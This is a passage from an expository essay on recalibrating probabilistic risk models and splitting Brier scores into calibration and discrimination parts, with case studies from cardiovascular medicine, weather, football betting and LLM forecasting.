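An analyst who knows the outcome rate in each risk group can also correct the measures that exaggeration distorts by *recalibrating*, which means replacing every predicted risk with the outcome rate of its group before calculating the measure. In the running example, recalibration changes both the timid and the bold predictions to 5, 10, 20 and 45%. All three forecasts from the first model then have a discrimination slope of 0.148, and the second model has one of 0.214. The IDI for switching from the bold forecast to the second model changes from −0.13 to +0.065, which has the right sign. Spread also becomes a sound measure, because it equals resolution in a calibrated forecast.

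These figures use long-run outcome rates, which in practice analysts must estimate from a limited number of cases. Estimation methods differ in how much they assume and how many parameters they fit.

### Shifting and stretching

The simplest method adds the same constant to the log-odds of every prediction so the average prediction matches the base rate. Analysts find the constant by fitting a logistic regression to the new outcomes, with the old log-odds as an "offset", a term whose weight is fixed at 1. This *intercept recalibration* assumes the model's odds are off by the same factor for everyone. According to *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models*, a study of stroke patients, analysts use it when they suspect the event is more or less common than it was in the original data. It would fully correct a forecast that doubled everyone's odds, but it doesn't change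 the timid and bold forecasts because their averages are already right.

*Logistic recalibration* estimates two numbers, a shift a and a stretch b:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Liou and colleagues corrected the malnutrition model this way. The method assumes that the model gives its predictors the right relative weights but exaggerates their overall effect, as an overfitted model does, or understates it. For the timid forecast, the best b is about 2.6, and the predictions become 6.6, 9.6, 17.6 and 46.1%. For the bold forecast, the best b is about 0.5, and the predictions become 6.0, 10.0, 18.1 and 45.9%. Both sets are close to the true rates but do not match them exactly, because the errors do not follow a straight line on the log-odds scale.

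| Forecast | Discrimination slope, uncorrected | After intercept shift | After logistic recalibration | After full recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, calibrated | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 |
| First model, timid | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.150 | 0.148 |
| First model, bold | 0.247 | 0.247 | 0.150 | 0.148 |
| Second model | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.217 | 0.214 |

These two corrections can achieve most of what a complete refit would. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* tested a model that predicts which of three outcomes an early pregnancy will have. Its Brier score on more recent patients was 0.172. Intercept recalibration lowered the score to 0.165, logistic recalibration to 0.158, and re-estimating all the model's coefficients to 0.157.

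Machine learning researchers often use *temperature scaling*, which for a yes-or-no event estimates the stretch b but not the shift. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) recommend it because a single number is hard to overfit. Without a shift, the stretch moves predictions away from 50% instead of the base rate. The best temperature scaling of the timid forecast lowers the highest group's prediction from 30% to 28%, although 45% of that group fall ill. Temperature scaling is a poor choice for uncommon events unless the average prediction would still be right after the stretch.

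### Errors that a shift and a stretch leave behind

A straight-line correction is a simple recalibration that makes the discrimination slope equal to the scaled Brier score. It multiplies each prediction's distance from the average by the factor that best fits the outcomes. For the bold forecast, this factor is 0.57, which changes the predictions to 9.1, 10.3, 14.8 and 45.8% and makes both measures equal to 0.142. Exaggeration can no longer raise the slope, because the correction would undo it. But two of the four predictions are still wrong by 4 or 5 percentage points.

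Pencina and colleagues found in 2016 that correcting the average prediction and the calibration slope is not always enough, and the earlier example of two hospitals shows why. The model's predictions are right at the first hospital but much too high at the second. Logistic recalibration of all 400 predictions together gives the right average and a calibration slope of 1, but it cannot lower the predictions at one hospital without also lowering similar predictions at the other.

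Two other methods can correct errors with more complicated shapes. *Isotonic regression* assumes only that the outcome rate never falls as the prediction rises. It sorts cases by predicted risk, and wherever one set of cases has a lower outcome rate than the set before it, it pools the two and assigns them their combined rate. It repeats this until no rate is lower than the one before. *Grouping* makes no such assumption. It assigns each group, or each narrow band of predictions, its observed outcome rate.

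| Method | Predictions at first hospital | Predictions at second hospital | Discrimination slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10%, 30% | 35%, 60% | 0.070 |
| Logistic recalibration | 11%, 19% | 21%, 29% | 0.026 |
| Isotonic regression | 10%, 20% | 20%, 30% | 0.031 |
| Grouping | 10%, 30% | 10%, 30% | 0.063 |

The last row is correct. Logistic recalibration moves the discrimination slope further from the correct value because it shrinks the real differences between patients to reduce the false difference between hospitals. Isotonic regression has the same problem, since it has to pool the first hospital's high-risk patients with the second hospital's low-risk ones.

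A calibration slope of 1 is therefore weak evidence that a model needs no further correction. Stevens and Poppe (2020) reviewed 33 papers that tested medical models and found that 17 used the slope as their only measure of calibration (*Use and misuse of the calibration slope*, conference abstract).

*Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (Sadatsafavi and Petkau, 2023) describes a test that detects more kinds of error and doesn't require dividing people into groups. The test orders people from lowest to highest predicted risk and keeps a running total of outcomes minus predictions. If the model is calibrated, the total behaves like a random walk around zero. For the timid forecast, with outcomes exactly at their long-run rates, the total falls to −15 after the first 200 people, stays there for the next 100 and returns to 0 at the end. The final 0 shows that the predictions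 are right on average, but a calibrated model would be unlikely to produce a dip of 15. Combining these two checks gives a p-value of about 0.01.

### Why estimated resolution is usually too high

Grouping makes the fewest assumptions, but it estimates one rate per group, often from few cases. Chance scatters the observed rates around the true ones, and the calculation counts this scatter as resolution. If group k has n_k of the n cases and a true outcome rate of π_k, the average overestimate is

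(1/n) Σ (1 − n_k/n) × π_k(1 − π_k)

The observed rate in a group has a variance of π_k(1 − π_k)/n_k, and the group's weight in the resolution is n_k/n. Multiplying the two gives π_k(1 − π_k)/n. The factor in brackets makes the bias slightly smaller because the base rate is calculated from the same cases.

The first model's true resolution is 0.024, and the bias is 0.001 with 400 cases and 0.010 with 40. The bias with 40 cases is about as large as the true difference in resolution between the two models, but it would mostly cancel in a comparison because the second model also has four groups and its bias is 0.009.

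The bias doesn't cancel if one model has more groups. Suppose a researcher with 40 cases splits each of the first model's groups in half at random, as a useless marker might. With eight groups, the bias is 0.024 instead of 0.010, so the marker appears to add 0.014 to the resolution. Replacing the first model with the second would add less than that. Whittemore's cross-classified model, which has more groups than either model it combines, has the same problem in small samples.

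The calibration part is also too high, by (1/n) Σ π_k(1 − π_k). With 40 cases, this excess is 0.014, so a perfectly calibrated forecast would on average look as badly calibrated as the bold forecast really is.

Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, show that the standard calculation overestimates the calibration part and underestimates the uncertainty, but can err in either direction on resolution. It can underestimate resolution when the group sizes also vary by chance. The bias is then approximately

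(1/n) × [Σ π_k(1 − π_k) − π(1 − π)]

This is negative if the groups separate cases almost perfectly, for example with outcome rates of 1% and 99%.

Ferro and Fricker prove that no unbiased way of splitting the score exists, and they propose one with smaller biases. With p_k for the observed rate in a group and p for the observed base rate, it is

corrected resolution = estimated resolution − (1/n) Σ p_k(1 − p_k) × n_k/(n_k − 1) + p(1 − p)/(n − 1)

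Suppose a sample contains 10 people from each of the first model's groups, and 0, 1, 2 and 5 people in those groups, respectively, fall ill. The correction lowers the estimated resolution from 0.035 to 0.025, close to the true 0.024. But the matching correction changes the calibrated forecast's calibration part from 0.001 to −0.013, and an average of squares cannot be negative. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) suggests applying only as much of the correction as keeps every part within its possible range.

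Siegert also tested the correction in simulations with 250 cases, six groups and a true resolution of 0.0292. The usual estimate was too high by 0.0032 on average, and the corrected one was too low by 0.0003. The corrected estimates varied slightly more from sample to sample, but their average squared error was about a tenth lower.

Correcting the bias does not remove the chance variation, which is often larger than the bias. In the simulations, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.008. Siegert also analysed ten years of daily forecasts of unusually warm days in Dresden. Even with more than 3,000 forecasts, the resolution of 0.054 had a margin of error of about 0.007.

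### Choosing the groups

When nearly every case has a different prediction, the analyst has to choose the bands. Wide bands lower the resolution because they merge people with different outcome rates, while narrow bands inflate it because they contain few cases. With a separate band for every case, every recalibrated prediction would be 0% or 100%, and the resolution would be as high as possible.

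Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted predicted against observed rates for 86 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, and got drastically different plots when they grouped the forecasts into 9, 10 and 11 equally wide probability bands. With a fixed number of bands, the estimated rates generally remain wrong however much data the analyst collects, so the number of bands should grow roughly as the cube root of the number of cases.

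They recommend isotonic regression, which sets the bands automatically. In the Niamey data, it gave the same corrected probability, 48%, to all of one system's forecasts between 40% and 81%. In their simulations, it estimated the outcome rates more accurately than every method of choosing bands that they tried, at every sample size. They then split the Brier score by subtraction, using the isotonic predictions as the recalibrated forecast.

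| Rain forecast for Niamey | Brier score | Calibration part | Discrimination part | Brier score after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's weather model | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.200 |
| Past rainfall records | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.212 |
| ECMWF's model with a statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.214 |
| Purely statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.188 |

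Isotonic regression reduces the bias in the discrimination part without eliminating it. If a forecaster put n days in random order, the discrimination part would average

π(1 − π) × (1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n) / n

With 86 days and the base rate in Niamey, this is about 0.011. Ten bands with equal numbers of days would give about 0.026. The differences of about 0.01 between some forecasts in the table are therefore hard to distinguish from chance.

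Isotonic regression can also change the AUC, because it creates ties wherever it pools cases. In the two-hospital example, it turns a wrong ordering into a tie, which raises the AUC from 0.578 to 0.617. In a small sample, it also pools cases that are in the wrong order only by chance, so an AUC calculated from the same data is too high.

### Recalibrating on separate data

Analysts can avoid much of this optimism by estimating the correction on one set of people and measuring performance on another. If they have too few people for this, they can split the data into several parts and correct the predictions in each part using data from the others.

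If an analyst recalibrates the first model by grouping 40 people, its average Brier score is 0.123 on those same people but 0.150 on new people, because the estimated rates contain chance errors. The uncorrected bold forecast also scores 0.150, so recalibrating it would gain nothing, and the uncorrected timid forecast scores 0.145, so recalibrating it would make it worse. With 400 people, the recalibrated score on new people is 0.138, which is better than both uncorrected forecasts.

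Logistic recalibration would do slightly better still with 400 people, since it estimates two numbers instead of four. Methods with weaker assumptions can correct more kinds of error but need more data to do it well.

Anyone who combines several models should recalibrate the combination, because an average of calibrated forecasts is generally not calibrated (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026, *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*).

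### What a model could do and what its users get

Researchers disagree about whether to judge models by their recalibrated scores or their original ones. A recalibrated score measures how well a model could perform if someone corrected its calibration. Jochen Bröcker's *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* calls it the potential score. The original score measures how well the predictions perform as issued.

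The main argument for potential scores is that they show developers what to work on. Recalibration can remove only systematic errors in the probabilities, so a developer who wants better discrimination has to use more of the information in the data or collect new information. Pohle applied this distinction to a survey of professional forecasters in the US. Their predictions of inflation and economic growth were much worse for the next quarter than for the current one, but showed no sign of miscalibration. The forecasters lacked information about the next quarter, so recalibration would not have helped.

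Berta and colleagues make a similar argument about training neural networks. Developers usually stop training when the total loss on a separate set of examples is lowest. But calibration error and discrimination error are lowest at different times, so this stopping point is a compromise that minimizes neither. Berta and colleagues recommend stopping when the loss after recalibration is lowest, then recalibrating the finished model. In their experiments, this gave a lower final loss for several kinds of model and data.

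The argument for original scores is that potential performance does not help users who never receive a corrected model. In Niamey, ECMWF's model had the second-best discrimination of the four forecasts, but its probabilities as issued scored worse than a forecast of the base rate every day, which scored 0.244. The potential score can also be hard to reach. Isotonic regression puts the potential score of ECMWF's model at 0.200, but the statistically corrected version scored 0.232. Part of the gap is probably due to fitting the isotonic regression to the same 86 days used for scoring.

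The relevant score therefore depends on whether someone will correct the model before using it. A clinic that plans to correct it should test the corrected version on new patients, because the potential score assumes a perfect correction.

### Finding out why the model is miscalibrated

Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, object to correcting a model's predictions without asking why they are wrong. In their example, researchers at Hospital A develop a model of cancer recurrence. Researchers at Hospital B find it miscalibrated there and recalibrate it. The miscalibration comes from a difference in how the two hospitals' pathologists examine tumours. If Hospital A's method is the usual one, most other hospitals would be better off with the original model. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's method, even Hospital B would be better off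 with the original.

Swaminathan and colleagues question the common advice to recalibrate models to "local" conditions, since nobody has settled whether local means a country, a city or a single hospital. About 5,000 US hospitals have intensive care units, many with fewer than five beds, and a separate study in each would be impractical. If researchers know why a model is miscalibrated, they can predict where else the same error will occur. Swaminathan and colleagues accept that a full investigation is not always possible and do not oppose recalibration once researchers have considered the cause.

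Their objection is mainly about which model doctors should use, and an analyst who recalibrates two models only to compare their discrimination puts neither into practice. But the cause of the miscalibration can still affect the comparison. One of their examples is a prostate cancer model developed from a screening trial, in which researchers recorded every participant's family history. Doctors' ordinary records tend to mention family history only when a relative had a serious cancer, so a recorded family history indicates a higher risk there than it did in the trial. Shifting or stretching the predictions would leave the weight on family history too low relative to the other predictors. The recalibrated model would then discriminate less well than a model that weighted the same measurements correctly, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the measurements were less informative.

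## How often calibration and discrimination come apart in practice

Researchers who check a model's calibration on new people often find errors, but many never check. *Prediction models for cardiovascular disease risk in the general population* is a systematic review that covers 363 models and 473 *external validations* (tests on people who did not contribute data to the model), according to a conference abstract of the review in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*. Researchers had externally validated only 36% of the models. They reported discrimination for 65% of the validations and calibration for 58%.

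The gap was wider in *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations*, which combined validations of three American models of heart disease risk. The reviewers asked 61 researchers for missing figures, and 19 could help. They still had to leave 9 validations out of the AUC analysis and 18 out of the calibration analysis. They measured calibration by the ratio of observed to expected events, which tests only whether the average prediction is right. *The C-index illusion* (da Silva and Alvares, 2026) cites a survey of 92 recent papers on survival models, which predict the time until an event. The overwhelming majority reported only the concordance index.

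Researchers may discard a good model if their test doesn't separate calibration from discrimination. *Research inefficiencies in external validation studies* describes researchers who tested a Framingham rule for heart disease risk, concluded that it performed poorly and did not try to correct it. Others then cited these conclusions to justify developing several new models, some possibly redundant.

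*Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning*, a Norwegian study, tested six existing models of high blood pressure risk on 17,852 people. Their AUCs were between 0.768 and 0.789, but all six overestimated the risk, and five had Brier scores no better than predicting the base rate for everyone. A simple recalibration that preserved the Framingham model's discrimination brought its net benefit close to that of the best new models. The spread of the predicted risks would have been a poor guide to discrimination here, because exaggerating everyone's risk also increases the spread.

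### Heart disease models in clinical trial patients

*Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models* (Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest set of direct measurements, from tests of 104 published models on clinical trial patients in 158 pairs of model and trial. In the 111 pairs with a published AUC for comparison, the median AUC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in the trials.

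Calibration was also poor. The median calibration slope was 0.77 when the trial's patients closely resembled the people in the original data, and 0.59 when they did not. Even with close resemblance, three-quarters of the slopes were 0.90 or lower. These models therefore usually make predictions that are too extreme in new patients.

A calibration slope of 0.59 means that the predictions are 1.7 times as far apart on the log-odds scale as they should be, so their variance on that scale is 2.9 times what it should be. With a slope of 0.77, the variance is 1.7 times what it should be. The predictions were most exaggerated in the less similar trials, where the models also discriminated less well. Judging the models by the spread of their predictions would therefore have overrated them most in those trials.

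Gulati and colleagues calculated the implied AUC for each pair. They attribute about half of the fall in AUC to the narrower range of patients in the trials, which the implied AUC reflects. The other half is the gap between the implied and actual AUCs. Applying this split to the medians gives an implied AUC of about 0.70, compared with an actual AUC of 0.64, so an analyst with only the predictions would have seen about half of the decline.

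For 91% of the models, at some cut-off between half and twice the event rate, doctors would have done better to treat everyone or nobody than to use the model. *Clinical Prediction Models for Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease* (Gulati, Brazil and colleagues, 2021), an earlier analysis of models for people without heart disease, calculated net benefit for 62 pairs of model and trial and showed where the harm occurs.

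| Cut-off | Pairs in which the model did worse than treating everyone or nobody |
|---|---|
| Half the event rate | 41 of 62 (66%) |
| Equal to the event rate | 5 of 62 (8%) |
| Twice the event rate | 31 of 62 (50%) |

This matches the simulations by Van Calster and Vickers, in which miscalibration did the least damage near the event rate. The typical prediction error was 60% of the event rate. Shifting the predictions reduced the error by a median of 57%, and shifting and stretching them reduced it by 97%. Re-estimating every coefficient did not improve calibration further. A two-parameter adjustment could therefore correct almost all of the calibration error without changing how patients ranked by predicted risk, although the researchers fitted and tested the corrections on the same patients.

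These results may overstate the problem for models in ordinary use. The 2022 study could test only 15% of the 674 candidate models, and in 64% of the pairs the trial's patients differed in a clinically important way from the people in the original data.

### Class weighting in a screening study

Miscalibration can also come from the way researchers train a model. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of model to identify people who had had a heart attack, using 442,067 people's answers to a US health survey. In the main comparison, which left out two answers that could reveal the diagnosis, the AUCs ranged only from 0.8395 to 0.8440.

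Only 5.7% of the respondents had had a heart attack. To give this small group enough influence in training, the researchers used *class weighting* for eight of the models, which makes the cases count as much in total as the non-cases. This multiplies everyone's predicted odds by about 17, so a person whose true risk is 5.7% gets a prediction of about 50%, and a person whose true risk is 1% gets about 14%.

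The weighted models' average calibration error was between 23.4 and 29.1 percentage points. Since weighting makes predictions too high, the average prediction must have been roughly 29 to 35%, five or six times the true rate. But the calibration slopes were between 0.91 and 1.20, near the ideal of 1, because weighting shifts the log-odds but barely changes their spread. An assessor who looked only at the AUC and the calibration slope would have found little wrong.

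Two other results confirm that the weighting caused the error. The two models trained without weighting had a calibration error of 0.010, and when Bin Tareaf and colleagues retrained two of the weighted models without weighting, their errors fell to 0.003 and 0.002. Isotonic regression, fitted on separate data, brought the calibration error of all ten models to 0.005 or less without changing their discrimination.

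Comparing the survey's models by spread would have been misleading. In the running example, class weighting would multiply the odds by 4 and change the first model's calibrated predictions from 5, 10, 20 and 45% to about 17, 31, 50 and 77%. The AUC would still be 0.754, but the spread would rise from 0.024 to 0.050 and the discrimination slope from 0.148 to 0.210. In the survey, both spread and slope would favour the eight weighted models over the two unweighted ones, but by AUC one unweighted model was the best of the ten and the other was the worst.

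The error did not harm the screening test, because the researchers chose the cut-off that found at least 85% of cases, whatever the predicted risk at that point. It would have mattered if they had told respondents their risk or used a fixed predicted risk as the cut-off.

### Hard drives and loans

Da Silva and Alvares examined whether calibration and discrimination also diverge outside medicine. They reproduced published survival models of hard-drive failure, loan default and users leaving an online platform. None of the three original papers had reported a calibration measure.

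The hard-drive model has a concordance index of 0.96, so it ranks almost every pair of drives correctly, but it fails *D-Calibration* (p ≈ 10⁻¹³⁶). This test uses the model's predicted chance that each drive would survive past the time it actually failed. In a calibrated model, these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The other six models also fail the test.

The p-value is this small more because of the number of drives, nearly 18,000, than because of the size of the error. The model predicted that 3.1% of drives would fail within 12 months, 8.3% within 24 and 12.4% within 36. The actual figures were 4.3%, 9.6% and 14.6%. Understating the risk by one or two percentage points could matter to someone ordering spare drives, but it would hardly distort a judgment based on spread. The test is also a weak check on future performance, because the researchers ran it on the same drives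 they used to fit the model.

The choice of drives is a bigger concern. To reproduce the published concordance, da Silva and Alvares had to include every failed drive but only healthy drives more than seven years old. As a result, 28% of the sampled drives had failed. The model would probably overstate the risk for ordinary drives by much more than the test detected.

For loans, a standard model had higher concordance than the other model (0.656 compared with 0.650) but a worse Brier score averaged over time (0.547 compared with 0.481). With only two models to rank, the researchers could not distinguish this reversal in ranking from chance.

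### Football and the betting market

The spread of predicted probabilities can also be an accurate guide to discrimination. Pitcan (2026), in *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?*, compared three sets of forecasts for 2,660 matches in Serie A, Italy's top football league. One came from a statistical model of how many goals each team scores and concedes, and another from bookmakers' final odds with their profit margin removed. The third, a baseline, gave every match the past frequencies of home wins, draws and away wins.

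| Forecaster | Calibration error, home wins | Calibration slope, home wins | Ranked probability score | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting market | 0.029 | 1.103 | 0.1905 | 54.8% |
| Goals model | 0.021 | 0.995 | 0.1972 | 53.4% |
| Past frequencies | 0.016 | 0.191 | 0.2318 | 40.6% |

The ranked probability score extends the Brier score to ordered outcomes. Lower scores are better, and a confident forecast of a home win is penalized more if the away team wins than if the match is a draw. The forecaster with the smallest calibration error had the worst score because it relied on past frequencies, which give almost no information about who will win a particular match.

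The goals model's slope is almost exactly 1, while the market's shows that its home-win forecasts are not quite extreme enough. Yet the market's forecasts are more spread out, and it scored better in all seven seasons, so choosing the forecaster with the greater spread would have been correct. If anything, the market's spread understates how well it separates matches, because its forecasts should be more extreme.

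Pitcan also tested whether the goals model contained information that the market lacked, much as Whittemore's cross-classified model does for risk factors. When Pitcan combined the two forecasts, the best predictions came from giving the goals model zero weight. A variant based on shots on target had a worse score than the goals model but received a weight of 35% when combined with it, so it contained information that the goals model lacked. When combined with the market, the variant also received zero weight.

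### Forecasts by language models

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested how well six language models could assign probabilities to 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a betting site for future events. The models were four versions of Anthropic's Claude and two of Alibaba's Qwen, released between September 2024 and December 2025, and they were given only the text of each question. On questions settled from mid-2025 onwards, the Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for always predicting the base rate. The larger Qwen model did about as well as the base rate, and the smaller one did worse.

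For Claude Opus, Li and colleagues split the score into its parts.

| | Settled by the end of 2024 | Settled from mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration part | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

The model had lower resolution on the later questions, meaning it was worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but its Brier score was better because improved calibration and a lower uncertainty term more than offset the loss. Miscalibration cancelled nearly half of the benefit of resolution on the earlier questions and about a third on the later ones. Resolution may have been higher on the earlier questions because the model could have learned many of the answers in training.

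Calibration errors of this size make spread almost useless as a guide to resolution. The later questions have a resolution of 0.034, but with that resolution and their calibration part, the spread could be anywhere between 0.006 and 0.086.

Miscalibration can also cancel the whole benefit of a model's discrimination. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models the results of related experiments and asked for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true. The hypotheses concerned the effects of drugs on gene activity, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and genetic variants linked to human traits. Half were true, and always predicting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25.

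OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an AUC of 0.737 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had 0.752, but both had slightly worse Brier scores than the constant prediction did. By Stern's approximate formulas, calibrated models with these AUCs would have Brier scores of about 0.20. The main fault was that both models' probabilities were too low. The spread of the probabilities would not have revealed this, because lowering every probability by the same amount leaves the spread unchanged.

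Igoe and colleagues found that telling the models to start from a probability of 50% improved calibration modestly but harmed discrimination. Platt scaling (logistic recalibration) greatly improved calibration but cannot change the AUC. Training a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on proper scoring rules improved both calibration and discrimination. The version with the best discrimination had an AUC of 0.820 and a Brier score of 0.177, but its calibration error, 0.066, was twice that of the versions that wrote out their probabilities. When the researchers trained a model on two of the three subjects and tested it on the third, calibration carried over but discrimination did not, because the model had learned how confident to be in general but not which hypotheses in the new subject were likely to be true.

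The choice of scoring rule for training also matters. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the same language model, GPT-OSS-120B, with each of five proper scoring rules as the reward. They tested it on 965 questions about news events, with five answers to each. They then estimated how much of each model's improvement in Brier score came from *bias* (probabilities that are too high or too low on average), *information* (variation in the forecasts that is related to the outcomes) and *noise* (variation that is not). The last three columns show these contributions as percentages of the untrained model's estimated Brier score, and a negative figure means the model got worse in that respect.

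| Scoring rule | AUC | Calibration error | Brier score | Gain from bias | Gain from information | Gain from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.725 | 0.110 | 0.186 | – | – | – |
| Logarithmic | 0.741 | 0.043 | 0.165 | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 0.751 | 0.057 | 0.165 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 0.735 | 0.054 | 0.168 | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8), which stresses low probabilities | 0.737 | 0.045 | 0.168 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
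| Beta(8,8), which stresses those near 50% | 0.737 | 0.095 | 0.173 | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

The trained models had similar AUCs, but the largest calibration error was more than twice the smallest. The model trained with Beta(8,8) gained as much information as the one trained with the Brier score, yet its calibration was only slightly better than the untrained model's. For all five scoring rules, more than half of the estimated improvement came from correcting bias, and a simple shift of the probabilities could probably have achieved much of that correction.

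Noise harms discrimination as well as calibration, because it puts questions in the wrong order. Taking the median of the five answers removed some of this noise and raised the Brier-trained model's AUC from 0.751 to 0.771, which recalibration could not have done.

Turtel and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds for the logarithmic and Brier rules. The average AUC was 0.7395 for both, so the Brier-trained model's lead in the table was probably chance. The logarithmic rule still gave a smaller average calibration error, 0.043 compared with 0.066. The Brier-trained models again had more information but also more noise. Information and noise both make forecasts vary more, so an analyst who judged the models by the spread of their forecasts would have counted the extra noise as skill.
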